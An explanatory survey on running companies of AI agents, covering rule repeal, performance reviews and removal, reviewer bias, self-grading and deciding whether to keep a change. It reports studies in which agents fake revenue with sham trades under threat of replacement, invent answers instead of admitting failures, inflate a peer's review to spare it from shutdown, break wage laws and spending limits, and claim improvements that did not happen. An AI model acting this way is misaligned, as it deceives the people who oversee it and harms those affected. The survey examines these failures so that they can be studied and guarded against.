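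*Agent Gym* (2026) suggests that when a rule constantly corrects the same mistake, developers should build the correction into the agent's permanent logic and drop the rule. The repeated corrections mean the agent itself has a fault, and removing the rule keeps the list short.

Deciding who may repeal a rule is harder. All 280 rules in sustained use listed the same two agents, the founder and the cofounder, as reviewers and approvers, because Relic's template fixed that pair. If those two share a blind spot, a bad rule could stay in force for a long time. Du and colleagues leave open who should be able to override or retire rules, but suggest trial periods and expiry dates. With an expiry date, the team would have to justify keeping a rule rather than removing it.

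Wider voting has its own problems. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents in a simulated fishery wrote laws as short programs, voted on them and lived under those that passed, including laws that could expel a member. How readily the agents sacrificed one another depended on how scarce the fish were and on one sentence of framing, so the wording of a repeal proposal might sway a vote as much as its merits do.

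There should be some rules that agents can't relax or remove. In Shi and colleagues' system, learned rules can add to the owner's fixed limits but never relax them. Zhou and colleagues' software removes a user's requirement only when the user explicitly withdraws it. A company could combine these approaches by letting agents repeal the rules they wrote, while only the owner can repeal the owner's rules. But an agent whose work is stuck might propose repeal just to finish its task, so the decision should be made by someone whose work doesn't depend on it.

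## Performance reviews, improvement plans and replacement

Unlike a standing rule, a performance review judges a single agent's work over several projects and can lead to that agent's removal. In Yu and colleagues' OneManCompany, the HR agent reviews each agent every three projects, considering the quality of its work, how often supervisors accepted that work, and how well the agent collaborated. An agent that fails three reviews in a row goes on a performance improvement plan, with targeted coaching, different assignments and closer supervision. If it fails one more review during the plan, the software shuts down the environment it runs in and flags the missing skill so that the HR agent can recruit a replacement. An agent that fails every review therefore leaves after its twelfth project.

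*Performance Reviews*, a page of OneManCompany's documentation, describes a slightly different process from the one Yu and colleagues describe. New recruits have a probation period, reviews are quarterly, and the human chief executive approves every decision, including removals, which Yu and colleagues call automated. The chief executive could stop a mistaken removal, given time to look into it. Neither account specifies a pass mark for the reviews.

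Yu and colleagues know of no earlier work that applies reviews, improvement plans and formal removal to AI agents, though earlier systems had parts of this. In *HASHIRU* (2025), a chief executive agent can fire worker agents after weighing their past success, the quality of their output and their cost. Hiring an agent that runs on a local model incurs a one-off charge, which discourages needless turnover. Another earlier system, DyLAN, selects agents by importance scores, according to *TheBotCompany* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026).

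### Selection and incentive

Reviews could improve a company through selection, by replacing a weak combination of instructions, notes, tools and model with a better one. This can work even if the agents don't know they are being reviewed. Reviews could also work through incentives, if agents behave differently because they know the consequences of a review. Removing an agent does not change the underlying model, so the threat of removal can affect other agents only through text they read.

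Yu and colleagues write that their HR process creates consequences "that make improvement non-optional". The process requires removing an agent after four straight failures, but it cannot ensure that the agent deserved to fail or that its replacement will do better. The researchers have not tested their claim, so support for it has to come from separate evidence on selection and on incentives.

### How often a sound agent would fail by chance

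Suppose a sound agent fails each review by bad luck with probability p, each review is independent of the others, and any pass resets the count. Let Eₖ be the expected number of further reviews before removal for an agent that has just failed k times in a row. One more review takes place, after which the agent either has k + 1 failures or starts again from zero:

Eₖ = 1 + pEₖ₊₁ + (1 − p)E₀, with E₄ = 0

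Solving these equations gives the expected number of reviews for a new agent:

E₀ = (1 − p⁴) / ((1 − p)p⁴)

The same formula applies to a weak agent, but with a higher p. The last column of the table shows the chance of removal within 16 reviews, which is about as many as 50 projects allow.

| Chance of failing a review | Expected reviews before removal | Expected projects | Removed within 16 reviews |
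|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11,110 | 33,330 | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 175 | 525 | 7% |
| 0.6 | 17 | 50 | 63% |
| 0.8 | 7 | 22 | 95% |

If reviews wrongly fail sound agents 30% of the time, the rule protects those agents fairly well. A company with ten of them would remove one about every 52 projects. This protection also delays the removal of poor agents, so an agent that fails 80% of its reviews stays for 22 projects on average.

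These figures assume that a pass ends the improvement plan, but Yu and colleagues don't specify whether it does. If the plan continues until the next failure, a sound agent with p = 0.3 lasts about 55 reviews instead of 175.

Chance can also make an improvement plan look effective. A sound agent that has failed three times by bad luck still has a 70% chance of passing the next review, even if the coaching does nothing. The plan also changes the agent's assignments, so it may pass because the work is easier. To find out whether plans help, a company would have to withhold them from some agents that have failed three times and compare their later reviews with those of agents on plans.

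### When the reviewer keeps making the same mistake

The organisation loses many more sound agents if one wrong verdict makes another more likely. Suppose the HR agent marks down agents that write short progress notes. A quarter of the sound agents write this way and fail 90% of their reviews, while the rest fail 10%. The overall failure rate is still 30%, but about 16% of sound agents are removed after four reviews, compared with 0.8% if errors were independent. The agents with short notes last about five reviews on average, and replacements that write the same way would soon be removed too.

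Errors can also compound if the reviewer reads the previous verdict. Suppose a sound agent has a 30% chance of failing a review after a pass but a 60% chance after a failure, because the reviewer now expects trouble. Its expected time to removal then falls from 175 reviews to about 25.

Both problems can occur in OneManCompany's procedure. The HR agent considers how often supervisors accepted an agent's work, so one unfair supervisor can lower the agent's score in every review. Earlier mistakes tend to become visible in the work of the last agent, so failure attribution can add a similar bias if it keeps blaming that agent.

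A lenient reviewer, by contrast, delays removal. If it misses half the failures of an agent that should fail 80% of its reviews, the expected time to removal rises from 7 reviews to 63, or 190 projects.

### How much a rating reflects the rater

Human performance ratings depend heavily on who gives them. *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) analysed two sets of more than 2,000 managers. Each manager was rated by two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and themselves. The raters' individual tendencies accounted for 62% of the variation in ratings in one set and 53% in the other, while the managers' performance accounted for only 21% and 25%. These ratings were meant to help the managers develop, so the figures might differ where jobs were at stake.

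Later work found a similar pattern but explained it more favourably. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues attributed more than 49% of the variation in supervisors' ratings to rater-related effects and more than 27% to general performance. They argue that the differences between raters are partly informative, because one supervisor may see an employee dealing with clients while another sees the same employee managing deliveries. Specific criteria such as teamwork explained only 1% to 11% of the variation. If the same holds for agents, OneManCompany's separate criteria may mostly repeat one overall impression.

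Researchers commonly put the reliability of a single supervisor's rating at 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect, based on how well two supervisors agree. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) found 0.68 for nonmanagerial jobs and advises against using one average for all jobs. Jackson and colleagues cite estimates of around 0.8 when two raters watch the same person do the same work at the same time. A company of agents can easily arrange this by giving two reviewers the same complete record.

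Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, apply the human findings to AI agents. They write the score that rater e gives to a piece of work x as

yₑ(x) = gₑ(θ(x)) + bₑ(x) + εₑ

Here θ is the true quality of the work, gₑ is the way the rater turns quality into a score, bₑ is the rater's bias, and εₑ is random error. OneManCompany has one HR agent, and with only one rater, a low score could mean poor work or a harsh rater, with no way to tell which from the score.

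Ren and Ahn had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, judge 259 answers from a business-analysis agent. Each model responded to yes-or-no questions about each answer, such as whether it contained concrete content, and fixed rules turned the responses into a score. About 86% of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers, and neither model was noticeably harsher. When the models instead gave each answer a single grade from 1 to 5, agreement was slightly lower, at 0.81 compared with 0.86.

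That result isn't really comparable with the human ones, though it looks far better. Ren and Ahn built the score only from questions on which the two models had already agreed well enough. They dropped, for example, the question of whether an answer claimed too much, which Opus flagged 53 times and Sonnet 15. Both models also come from the same company, and a bias they share would count as a real difference in quality.

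Two reviewers can also agree because they have both missed the same evidence. To save money, Ren and Ahn at first gave the models only the beginning and end of long answers, which for detailed reports meant about 6% of the text. Based on these excerpts, 90% of the reports seemed free of contradictions. When the models read 20 reports in full, they found only one that had no contradictions. An HR agent that works from summaries of three projects could make the same mistake.

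Agents under review may also hide problems. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave agents files they could not open. Kimi-K2 guessed or made up an answer instead of reporting the failure in 97.5% of cases, and GPT-4.1, which had the lowest rate on this task, did so in 27.5%. Newer models may do better, but a review based on agents' own reports would still favour an agent that hides its failures over one that admits them.

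The reviewer may not be neutral either. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models reviewing a peer inflated its score when a low score would have led to its shutdown. A later replication on five models confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. This is a reason to have the HR agent describe the evidence and let a fixed rule or a person decide the outcome. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the workers also comes close to grading itself.

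### What changes when the company replaces an agent

The HR agent could replace a removed agent by recruiting the same package of instructions, tools and working principles again, or by choosing a different package that uses either the same model or a different one. Which option would help depends on why the old agent failed.

| Cause of the failed reviews | Same package and model | New package, same model | New package and model |
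|---|---|---|---|
| A bad note the agent wrote | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Poor original instructions or tools | No help | Can help | Can help |
| A skill the model lacks | No help | Unlikely to help | Can help |
| Unusually hard work or an unfair reviewer | No help | No help | No help |

In the first row, the company could get the same benefit by deleting the note instead of replacing the agent. Suppose the server engineer behind the faulty checkout page had written "Always send prices in dollars" in its working principles. Recruiting a fresh copy would remove that line, along with everything useful the agent had learned. In the second row, better instructions or tools could help without replacing the agent, so replacement makes most sense when the model itself cannot do the work.

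According to OneManCompany, removing an agent includes reassigning or closing its tasks and cleaning up its data. Standing rules survive because they belong to the company, but neither the documentation nor the paper describes a handover of the agent's own notes. If those notes were lost when the company replaced the agent that compiles sales reports, the new agent might have to relearn that one client's spreadsheets use commas as decimal points.

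A company could avoid this by passing on notes about clients and projects. Notes can be useful even to a different model, as Cao and colleagues found with the lessons their teams had learned. But somebody has to check the notes first, because if the bad note caused the failures, copying the whole file would undo the benefit of replacing the agent.

In TheBotCompany, three permanent managers handle planning, implementation and verification. They hire workers for particular stages of a software project and retire them as its needs change. When Lyu and colleagues ran the system on four long projects without human guidance, important knowledge stayed with the managers. For example, while the team built a program for typesetting documents, the planning manager kept a list of changes that had made the output worse. The list grew to nine entries, and hiring or retiring workers did not affect it.

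Keeping the list did not always prevent repeated mistakes. When the list had eight entries, the planning manager proposed using one of the failed techniques on headings, because the list mentioned it only for paragraphs, and the output got worse again. The manager added this failure to the list but later proposed the same idea with different spacing, which also made the output worse.

On five difficult programming problems, TheBotCompany averaged 53.2 out of 80 on automated tests, compared with 43.6 for Claude Code running the same model. This is encouraging for the system as a whole, but Lyu and colleagues ran each problem only once and didn't compare teams that could retire workers with teams that could not. In AGORA's experiments, described under team retrospectives, dropping a member sometimes coincided with a large gain, but in those cases the team had concluded that the role was unnecessary.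 Neither result shows that replacing an agent for failing its reviews improves later work.

### Whether threats make agents work better

There is little evidence that threatening a model makes it more capable. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) threatened models or offered them money before asking them questions from difficult academic benchmarks. Neither approach had a meaningful effect on overall performance. Results on individual questions sometimes changed dramatically, but the researchers found no reliable way to predict which questions a prompt would help with. The study only used test questions, though, and an agent working on a long project has more ways to respond to a threat.

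*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) more closely simulated the situation of an agent facing removal, using a coffee market in which agents run six firms, including two rival roasters. Each roaster had 30 days to reach $20,000 in revenue, more than any model had managed without a target. The instructions included "Hit it, you keep the role. Miss it, you are replaced" and a statement that profit and costs would not count.

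GPT-6 Astra, which ran one roaster, responded by proposing sham trades. In a typical case, the two roasters sold each other 30 kg of coffee at about 60 times the market price so each could record $30,000 in revenue. Sugiura and colleagues also tried a profit target of $8,000. They first let the firms value unsold stock in their accounts at the price they had paid, then had it marked down to recent market prices. The table shows how many of three runs included a sham trade.

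| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Profit target, loose accounts | Profit target, strict accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In earlier 90-day runs without a revenue target, Astra never messaged a rival that Sonnet managed. With the target, it proposed a sham trade to Sonnet on the first day, and Sonnet refused. The threat may not have caused this, because Sugiura and colleagues also introduced the target and told the agents to ignore profit. They did not test the target without the threat.

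One extra sentence stopped the sham trades in all three runs with two Astra agents, whether it warned of an outside audit or called such trades fraud. With the audit warning, average revenue fell from $34,514 to $17,252 and a profit of $187 became a loss of $2,065, because the agents now tried to meet the target by selling real coffee below cost. Calling the trades fraud had a similar effect. A performance review based only on revenue would therefore keep the agents that cheated and remove the ones that obeyed.

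Stricter profit rules made sham trades rarer but did not remove the motive for them. Near the end of the run under these rules, the two Astra agents stopped selling specialty coffee to shops and sold it to each other at the highest price the rules allowed.

*EAIR* (2026) tested pressure that looks more like an improvement plan. Agents handled customer contacts over a simulated quarter, with a $40 limit on total compensation payments. The strong-pressure condition had harsher instructions, a dashboard showing consequences, and a total of 139 warnings from a manager. Average payments rose from $62.83 under mild pressure to $71.96 under strong pressure, and the agents broke the limit more often. Success on the service target was 7.3% in both conditions.

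Reviewing agents one at a time might not have caught the problem. Of the 60 simulated quarters, 48 went over the limit, and in 47 of those the excess came from several agents making payments that each was allowed to make.

Even without warnings, a target can cause violations if agents can't reach it lawfully. In one simulation in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), the target for wage costs eventually fell to 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five of eight models then paid illegal wages. In a matched version where the target did not become stricter, the agents always complied. The change came suddenly, as soon as the target fell below the legal minimum, so a company cannot count on small violations as an early warning. An improvement plan should therefore set goals that the agent can reach within the rules.

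Knowing that an action is wrong may not stop an agent from taking it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) placed agents in 40 situations where a performance target conflicted with ethical, legal or safety limits. Models often judged their own conduct unethical afterwards. Pressure can also arise without a target or threat. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) found that longer tasks and unreliable tools made agents less likely to meet users' explicit requirements. An agent may be failing its reviews because of these conditions, and a warning would only add to the pressure.

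None of these studies isolates the threat of removal, but together they don't support the idea that consequences make improvement unavoidable. A company can get the benefits of selection without mentioning removal in its agents' instructions. An agent on an improvement plan needs to know what was wrong with its work and what to do differently, and the HR agent can explain both without saying that the agent might be removed.

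## Whether agents can grade their own work

In OneManCompany, language models write the post-task reflections, the supervisors' verdicts, the self-assessments for retrospectives and the performance reviews. These judgements can be wrong if a model misses its own mistakes or favours work that resembles its own.

Researchers noticed both problems early. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. According to Park and Choi's *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), researchers had seen by 2023 that models acting as judges preferred answers like their own, and found in 2024 that the better a model was at recognising its own writing, the more it preferred that writing. Some of these tests were too simple, however. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out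 that a strong model that always picks its own answer over a much weaker model's may just be right.

### Revising a first answer

More recent models give mixed results. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open-weight models by having them answer questions and then reconsider their answers without new information. Reconsidering lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test: 20 of 28 on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning.

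The result depends on how good the model was to begin with. Let A be the share of answers that were right at first, R the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, and H the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

Δ = (1 − A)R − AH

When Llama 3.1 70B reviewed its reading comprehension answers, it corrected 35% of the wrong ones and spoiled only 5.4% of the right ones. Its score still fell by 1.1 percentage points, because 89% of its answers had been right at first. With the same two rates, a model that started at 60% would have gained about 11 points. Reviewing its own answers therefore becomes riskier as an agent gets better. Stronger models may also correct a smaller share of their own errors than weaker models do, according to a study by Li cited in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026).

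The wording of the request matters too. Zhang tried five instructions on 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy on the reading questions. A neutral instruction lowered it least. Pressing the models harder to change their answers made them change more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A reflection prompt that assumes something went wrong could have a similar effect.

Self-correction works much better when the model can check its answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) includes logic puzzles in which the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The table shows accuracy before and after revision on these puzzles and two other tests.

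| Model | Logic puzzles | Multiple-choice reasoning | Expert-level questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 27.8% → 26.5% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 35.0% → 34.5% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 39.0% → 42.8% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 42.0% → 47.8% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 84.0% → 85.1% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

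Revision rarely spoiled a correct puzzle solution, but when Claude Haiku 4.5 revised its answers to the multiple-choice questions, it changed 12.75% of them from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues also had two models rate how easily someone could check the answers to each kind of reasoning question. Revision tended to help more on the kinds rated easier to check, with a correlation of 0.65.

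Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may be better at noticing their own errors. But better models still need outside information. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) surveyed earlier experiments and found that self-correction alone gave mixed and often negative results, while outside or stronger feedback improved on the baseline in every comparison it lists.

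### Preferring familiar work

Current models still favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown in random order without the names of the models that wrote them.

Ansari and colleagues separated favouritism from quality by comparing the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave it. A model that ranks its own answer second when the others rank it fifth on average has a bias of three places. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

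Hiding the authors' names is therefore not enough to make a review fair. Showing the names slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same questions. Letting the judges rank the answers without written criteria made almost no difference. Ansari and colleagues suspect that models respond to a familiar style or to their own idea of what makes a good answer. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found stronger favouritism on answers that a judge recognised as its own, which fits this explanation if the answers that models recognise are their most typical ones. Self-review can also fail for a simpler reason, because an agent that writes down a false belief will probably still hold it during the review.

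A strict grader can still be biased. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher, presumably because it marked the competing answers down even more. An HR agent that gives low scores may therefore still favour some workers. A model that prefers its own work is sometimes right, however. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, and the panel as a whole also ranked them first by a wide margin.

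Choosing a reviewer from the same model family may not help much. Ansari and colleagues found that, on average, judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each judge's own answer, so it does not show whether judges favour the other model in their family. The researchers had not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' judgements, so their results only measure how far each model departs from the other models, which may share mistakes.

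### One agent under three evaluators

These studies mostly concern single answers, whereas an agent organisation has to judge whether a change to its work was an improvement. Park and Choi tested this in July 2026 with an agent that edited a sign-up website. In each round, the agent changed the page, the steps or the wording to attract more sign-ups, and an evaluator accepted the change or rejected it, in which case the software undid it.

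The agent, its tools and its task stayed the same, while the evaluator varied:

- **The agent's own verdict.** The software accepted any change that the agent had made and described as an improvement.
- **A strong judge.** A more capable model read the full files, the latest changes and its own past verdicts. Its instructions were to demand evidence, reject by default, and beware of decorative additions that make a page slower.
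- **Simulated users.** A program worked out how many users would sign up, and accepted a change only if the number rose.

The program based each user's chance of signing up on four features of the site: whether it had a clear button, how large the page was, how many steps there were and how long the text was. It reused the same random numbers in each round, so chance could not make an improvement look like a loss. It ran on a separate network that the agent could not reach. Park and Choi confirmed this before each run by having the agent try to fetch a secret text from the program, which it failed to do.

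Each arrangement ran three times for six rounds, starting from an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

| Evaluator | Changes accepted | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Real improvements rejected | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own verdict | 18 of 18 | 56% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Strong judge | 9 of 18 | 44% | 38% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulated users | 8 of 18 | 0% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

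The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of its changes brought no improvement. In one run, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The agent then added a line of praise from users, an email box and a testimonial. Each addition lowered sign-ups, which fell to 91, but the agent recorded six improvements in a row.

The strong judge was more selective, but four of the nine changes it accepted made the site worse, and it rejected three of the eight real improvements. It approved a new banner with a list of benefits, calling it a clean change that would make signing up easier, but sign-ups fell by 23. The judge could work out the page's size from the files, but nothing it read showed how users would respond.

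The zeros in the bottom row are guaranteed, because an evaluator that accepts a change only when sign-ups rise cannot accept a harmful one or let the site get worse. The informative figures are the error rates of the other two evaluators.

The top row is also a weak test of self-grading, because nobody asked the agent to examine its change critically and the software treated the agent's description as a verdict. The result shows what happens when a team accepts every claim of progress, but a careful self-review might do better.

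Park and Choi also tested whether seeing the sign-up figures, which the simulated-user evaluator reported after every round, helped the agent. When they told the agent only whether its change had passed, the final average was 110.0 sign-ups instead of 113.0. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rejecting bad changes, although three runs of each version are too few to rule out a moderate effect from the figures.

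### When the judge could see success

Park and Choi then gave the same agent and evaluators a task they expected the judge to do well on. The site had to have a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and 40 to 80 words of text. Every evaluator received these five requirements, and anyone could check the files against them.

With the strong judge, the share of accepted changes that brought no gain fell from 44% to zero, and every real improvement was accepted. The judge correctly rejected the polishing that the agent kept doing after the site met all five requirements. When the agent judged its own work, half of the accepted changes still brought no gain, although here they were mostly harmless.

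An earlier version of the experiment cut off part of what the judge read, and 17% of the changes the judge accepted brought no gain. That rate fell to zero after Park and Choi supplied the full text, the latest changes and the judge's past verdicts. So even when a task is checkable in principle, the judge has to receive the evidence. Park and Choi also describe a 2026 study by Advani in which agents declared success when they had failed. A program could check the true result, but no combination of five judges and five prompts caught these false claims reliably.

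### How far the experiment reaches

This was a pilot with one agent, one stronger judge and one open-ended task. The exact error rates depend on the simulator, whose designers chose how much each feature mattered. If praise from users had raised sign-ups, the judge would have looked more accurate. Park and Choi reply that real users are also hard to predict, and cite research on online experiments in which roughly two-thirds of the ideas experts found plausible failed to help. That research supports their general point, but not the figure of 44%.

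The simulator could also reward the wrong thing. One of the three improvements the judge rejected was removing a verification step. The judge objected that this would only add unverified sign-ups, and on a real site that objection might well have been right. An outside check measures only what its designers decided to count. Real sales or sign-ups also arrive late and vary by chance, so a company would need a statistical test before accepting a change.

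Park and Choi also departed from their draft plan by counting accepted changes that lowered sign-ups as errors. The plan had counted only those that left sign-ups exactly the same. Every unhelpful change that the first two evaluators accepted on the open-ended task had lowered sign-ups, so all three evaluators would have had an error rate of zero under the original definition. The new definition makes more sense, and Park and Choi report the results under both.

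The idea for the experiment came from a real web service where an agent system ran for 61 rounds over about six weeks. The system judged its own progress by whether it had produced a new analysis, and it accepted all 57 rounds it evaluated. Meanwhile, visits, sign-ups and payments were flat or zero. After the operators switched to an outside evaluator that looked at real results, the agents turned from writing analyses to releasing changes. There was no comparison group, so something else could have caused the shift.

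### Why more reviewers may not help

*Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) uses a simulation to examine when adding more reviewers can make up for a biased or careless one. Reviewers can agree because they are right, because they share a blind spot, or because one copies another.

Suppose two agents check 1,000 pieces of work, and each is wrong 10% of the time when judging alone. The second agent sees the first one's verdict before giving its own. Let q be the error rate, ρ the chance that both agents' judgements come from the same source of error, and η the chance that the second agent simply copies the first. Wang shows that the agents disagree with probability

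2q(1 − q)(1 − ρ)(1 − η)

Swapping ρ and η doesn't change the result. In one company, the agents share a source of error on 80% of the work and never copy (ρ = 0.8, η = 0). In another, their errors are independent, but the second agent copies the first 80% of the time (ρ = 0, η = 0.8). The table shows what each company's records would contain, and what would happen if the second agent had to give its verdict before seeing the first agent's.

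| Company and type of review | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors, first verdict visible | 882 | 82 | 36 |
| Copying, first verdict visible | 882 | 82 | 36 |
| Shared errors, first verdict hidden | 882 | 82 | 36 |
| Copying, first verdict hidden | 810 | 10 | 180 |

When the second agent can see the first's verdict, the two companies' records look the same, even if someone later works out which verdicts were correct. In the copying company, the first agent makes 100 errors. The second copies 80 of them and independently repeats 2 of the other 20, so both are wrong on 82 pieces of work. In the company with shared errors, both agents are wrong on 80 of the 800 pieces of work where they share a source of error and on 2 of the remaining 200, which also makes 82. A manager who assumed the reviewers were independent would expect only 10 joint errors.

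The companies need different remedies. Hiding the first verdict from the second agent prevents copying, so the second agent disagrees with 90 of the first agent's 100 errors instead of 18. It doesn't fix shared errors, which require a different kind of reviewer. A company could find out which problem it has by hiding the first verdict on a random sample of work and checking whether disagreement rises.

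Larger groups have the same weakness. Wang simulated one agent that proposes an answer and three that review it, all with the same 10% error rate and a small amount of shared error. When the reviewers never copied the proposal, all four agents agreed on 69.1% of tasks and the majority was wrong on 3.52%. When each reviewer copied it 80% of the time, all four agreed on 91.2% of tasks, which made the group look much more certain, but the majority was wrong on 9.64%, barely better than one agent working alone.

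A person can help such a team even if they make more mistakes than the agents. In another of Wang's comparisons, people were wrong 20% of the time and agents 10%, and asking a person cost four times as much as asking an agent. When the agents' errors were independent, the most accurate arrangement within the budget used seven agents and no people. When the agents all made the same errors, adding more of them would only have repeated those errors, so the most accurate arrangement used one person to propose an answer, one agent to review the question without seeing that answer, and a second person to settle disagreements.

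Measuring these problems also costs money. In one simulated company with a lot of copying, regular paid checks helped the company choose a better review arrangement and cut errors from 3.52% to 1.77%. It still ended up slightly worse off than a company that always used hidden verdicts and bought no checks. The checks paid for themselves in only one of Wang's six simulated settings.

These results depend on assumptions that Wang chose. In the simulation, a reviewer that copies an earlier verdict learns nothing from it, but a real reviewer might. Still, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw a similar problem in their simulated trading firm, where agents that read one another's assessments came to agree in blaming an innocent colleague. The models that inflated a peer's score to save it from shutdown suggest that reviewers could also agree on a wrong verdict by protecting the agent under review.

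### How agent teams rate themselves

Asking a team how well it did takes less effort than any of these checks. In *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025) had teams of small models answer questions that tested everyday and social reasoning, then rate their work from 1 to 5. Some teams debated as equals and voted, while others had a leader who gave instructions and made the final decision.

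The teams' ratings of their own performance tracked accuracy only some of the time. Teams of equals were about five percentage points more accurate on average than teams with a leader, but their ratings did not differ significantly. Giving agents made-up identities, with an age, sex, ethnicity and type of job, lowered accuracy slightly, by 1.35 points among equals and 0.3 points in teams with a leader, and the teams' ratings fell as well.

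Agents also misjudged how well they worked together. Those in teams with a leader were more confident that their teammates had understood them, but GPT-4o rated these teams lower on mutual understanding after reading a sample of the conversations. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy scores, because GPT-4o's ratings correlated only moderately (0.42) with human readers' ratings.

Muralidharan and colleagues call the agents overconfident, although their confidence dropped after they did the task. The study compares averages between groups of teams and does not report whether a team gave itself lower ratings on the questions it got wrong. A company could test this by asking agents to rate each piece of work before an outside check, then comparing the ratings of work that passed with those of work that failed. If the two sets look alike, the company should ignore the ratings.

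### Work that agents can grade themselves

Self-grading is most reliable when the agent has a clear requirement to check its work against and all the evidence it needs. The agent also has to carry out the check. On Park and Choi's list of five requirements, the agent's claims were unreliable even though success was easy to see.

| Work | What shows success | Can the agents grade it? |
|---|---|---|
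| A web page with a required form and three steps | The page itself | Yes, by checking each requirement |
| A program with a written specification | How the program behaves when it runs | Yes, if the tests cover the specification and the agents cannot weaken them |
| A sales report | The figures, and what the client needs | Only the figures and any stated requirements |
| A page meant to attract customers | What customers do | No |

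Many jobs combine several of these kinds of work. The agent that compiles the monthly sales report can add up the figures again and confirm that every region appears, but only the client can say whether the report makes the right comparison.

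## Deciding whether to keep a change

An acceptance gate is a test that a proposed change must pass before a team keeps it. The simplest gate runs the old and new versions on the same questions and keeps the new one if it scores higher. Even when nobody can tamper with the scores, this rule makes many mistakes, because a language model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

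In *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed this by testing an unchanged system twice on the same 462 questions. The first time, it got 345 right and 117 wrong. The second time, it got 39 of those 117 right and 22 of those 345 wrong, so its accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points. If an agent had edited the system between the two tests, the gate would have counted the gain as an effect of the edit.

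### Repairs, regressions and chance flips

A repair is a question that the old version got wrong and the new one gets right. A regression is the reverse. If both versions answer the same N questions, the questions whose outcome stays the same cancel out, so

change in accuracy = (repairs − regressions) / N

In the example above, this is (39 − 22)/462, or 3.7%. The net figure doesn't show how much has changed. On a 100-question test, an edit that repairs 3 answers and breaks none gains three points, and so does one that repairs 23 and breaks 20 that used to be right.

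A chance flip is a change of outcome that would have happened without any edit. All 61 changes in the example were chance flips. After a real edit, some of the apparent repairs and regressions are also chance flips, and testing each version once cannot show which ones. Fang and colleagues retested unchanged systems. In three of them, about half of the questions that went from wrong on the first test to right on the second were wrong again on the third.

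Most of these flips occurred because the model wrote a different answer. Regrading the same answers changed 0.4% of verdicts, while having the system write new answers changed 7.5%. Turning off the model's random sampling did not solve the problem, because the online service still returned different text for identical prompts.

### Four methods tested repeatedly

Fang and colleagues examined four self-improvement methods: EvolveMem, AutoResearchClaw, MemPro and GEPA. All four worked on agent memory, the software that stores facts from past conversations and retrieves them to answer questions. In each round, an agent tests the current memory system on development questions, looks at the failures and edits the system. The method keeps the edit if the score rises.

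The researchers tested each method's final version three more times to see how much its score varied by chance. They counted an accepted step as within the noise if it changed the score by less than two standard deviations. The table gives the results for LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations.

| Method | Outcomes that flip on a retest | Accepted steps within the noise |
|---|---|---|
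| EvolveMem | 2.7% | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| AutoResearchClaw, four settings | 2.4% to 3.2% | 54 of 91 (59%) |
| GEPA | 10.8% | 15 of 17 (88%) |
| MemPro | 8.7% | 22 of 23 (96%) |

A step within the noise may still be a real improvement, but a method that tests each version once can't tell.

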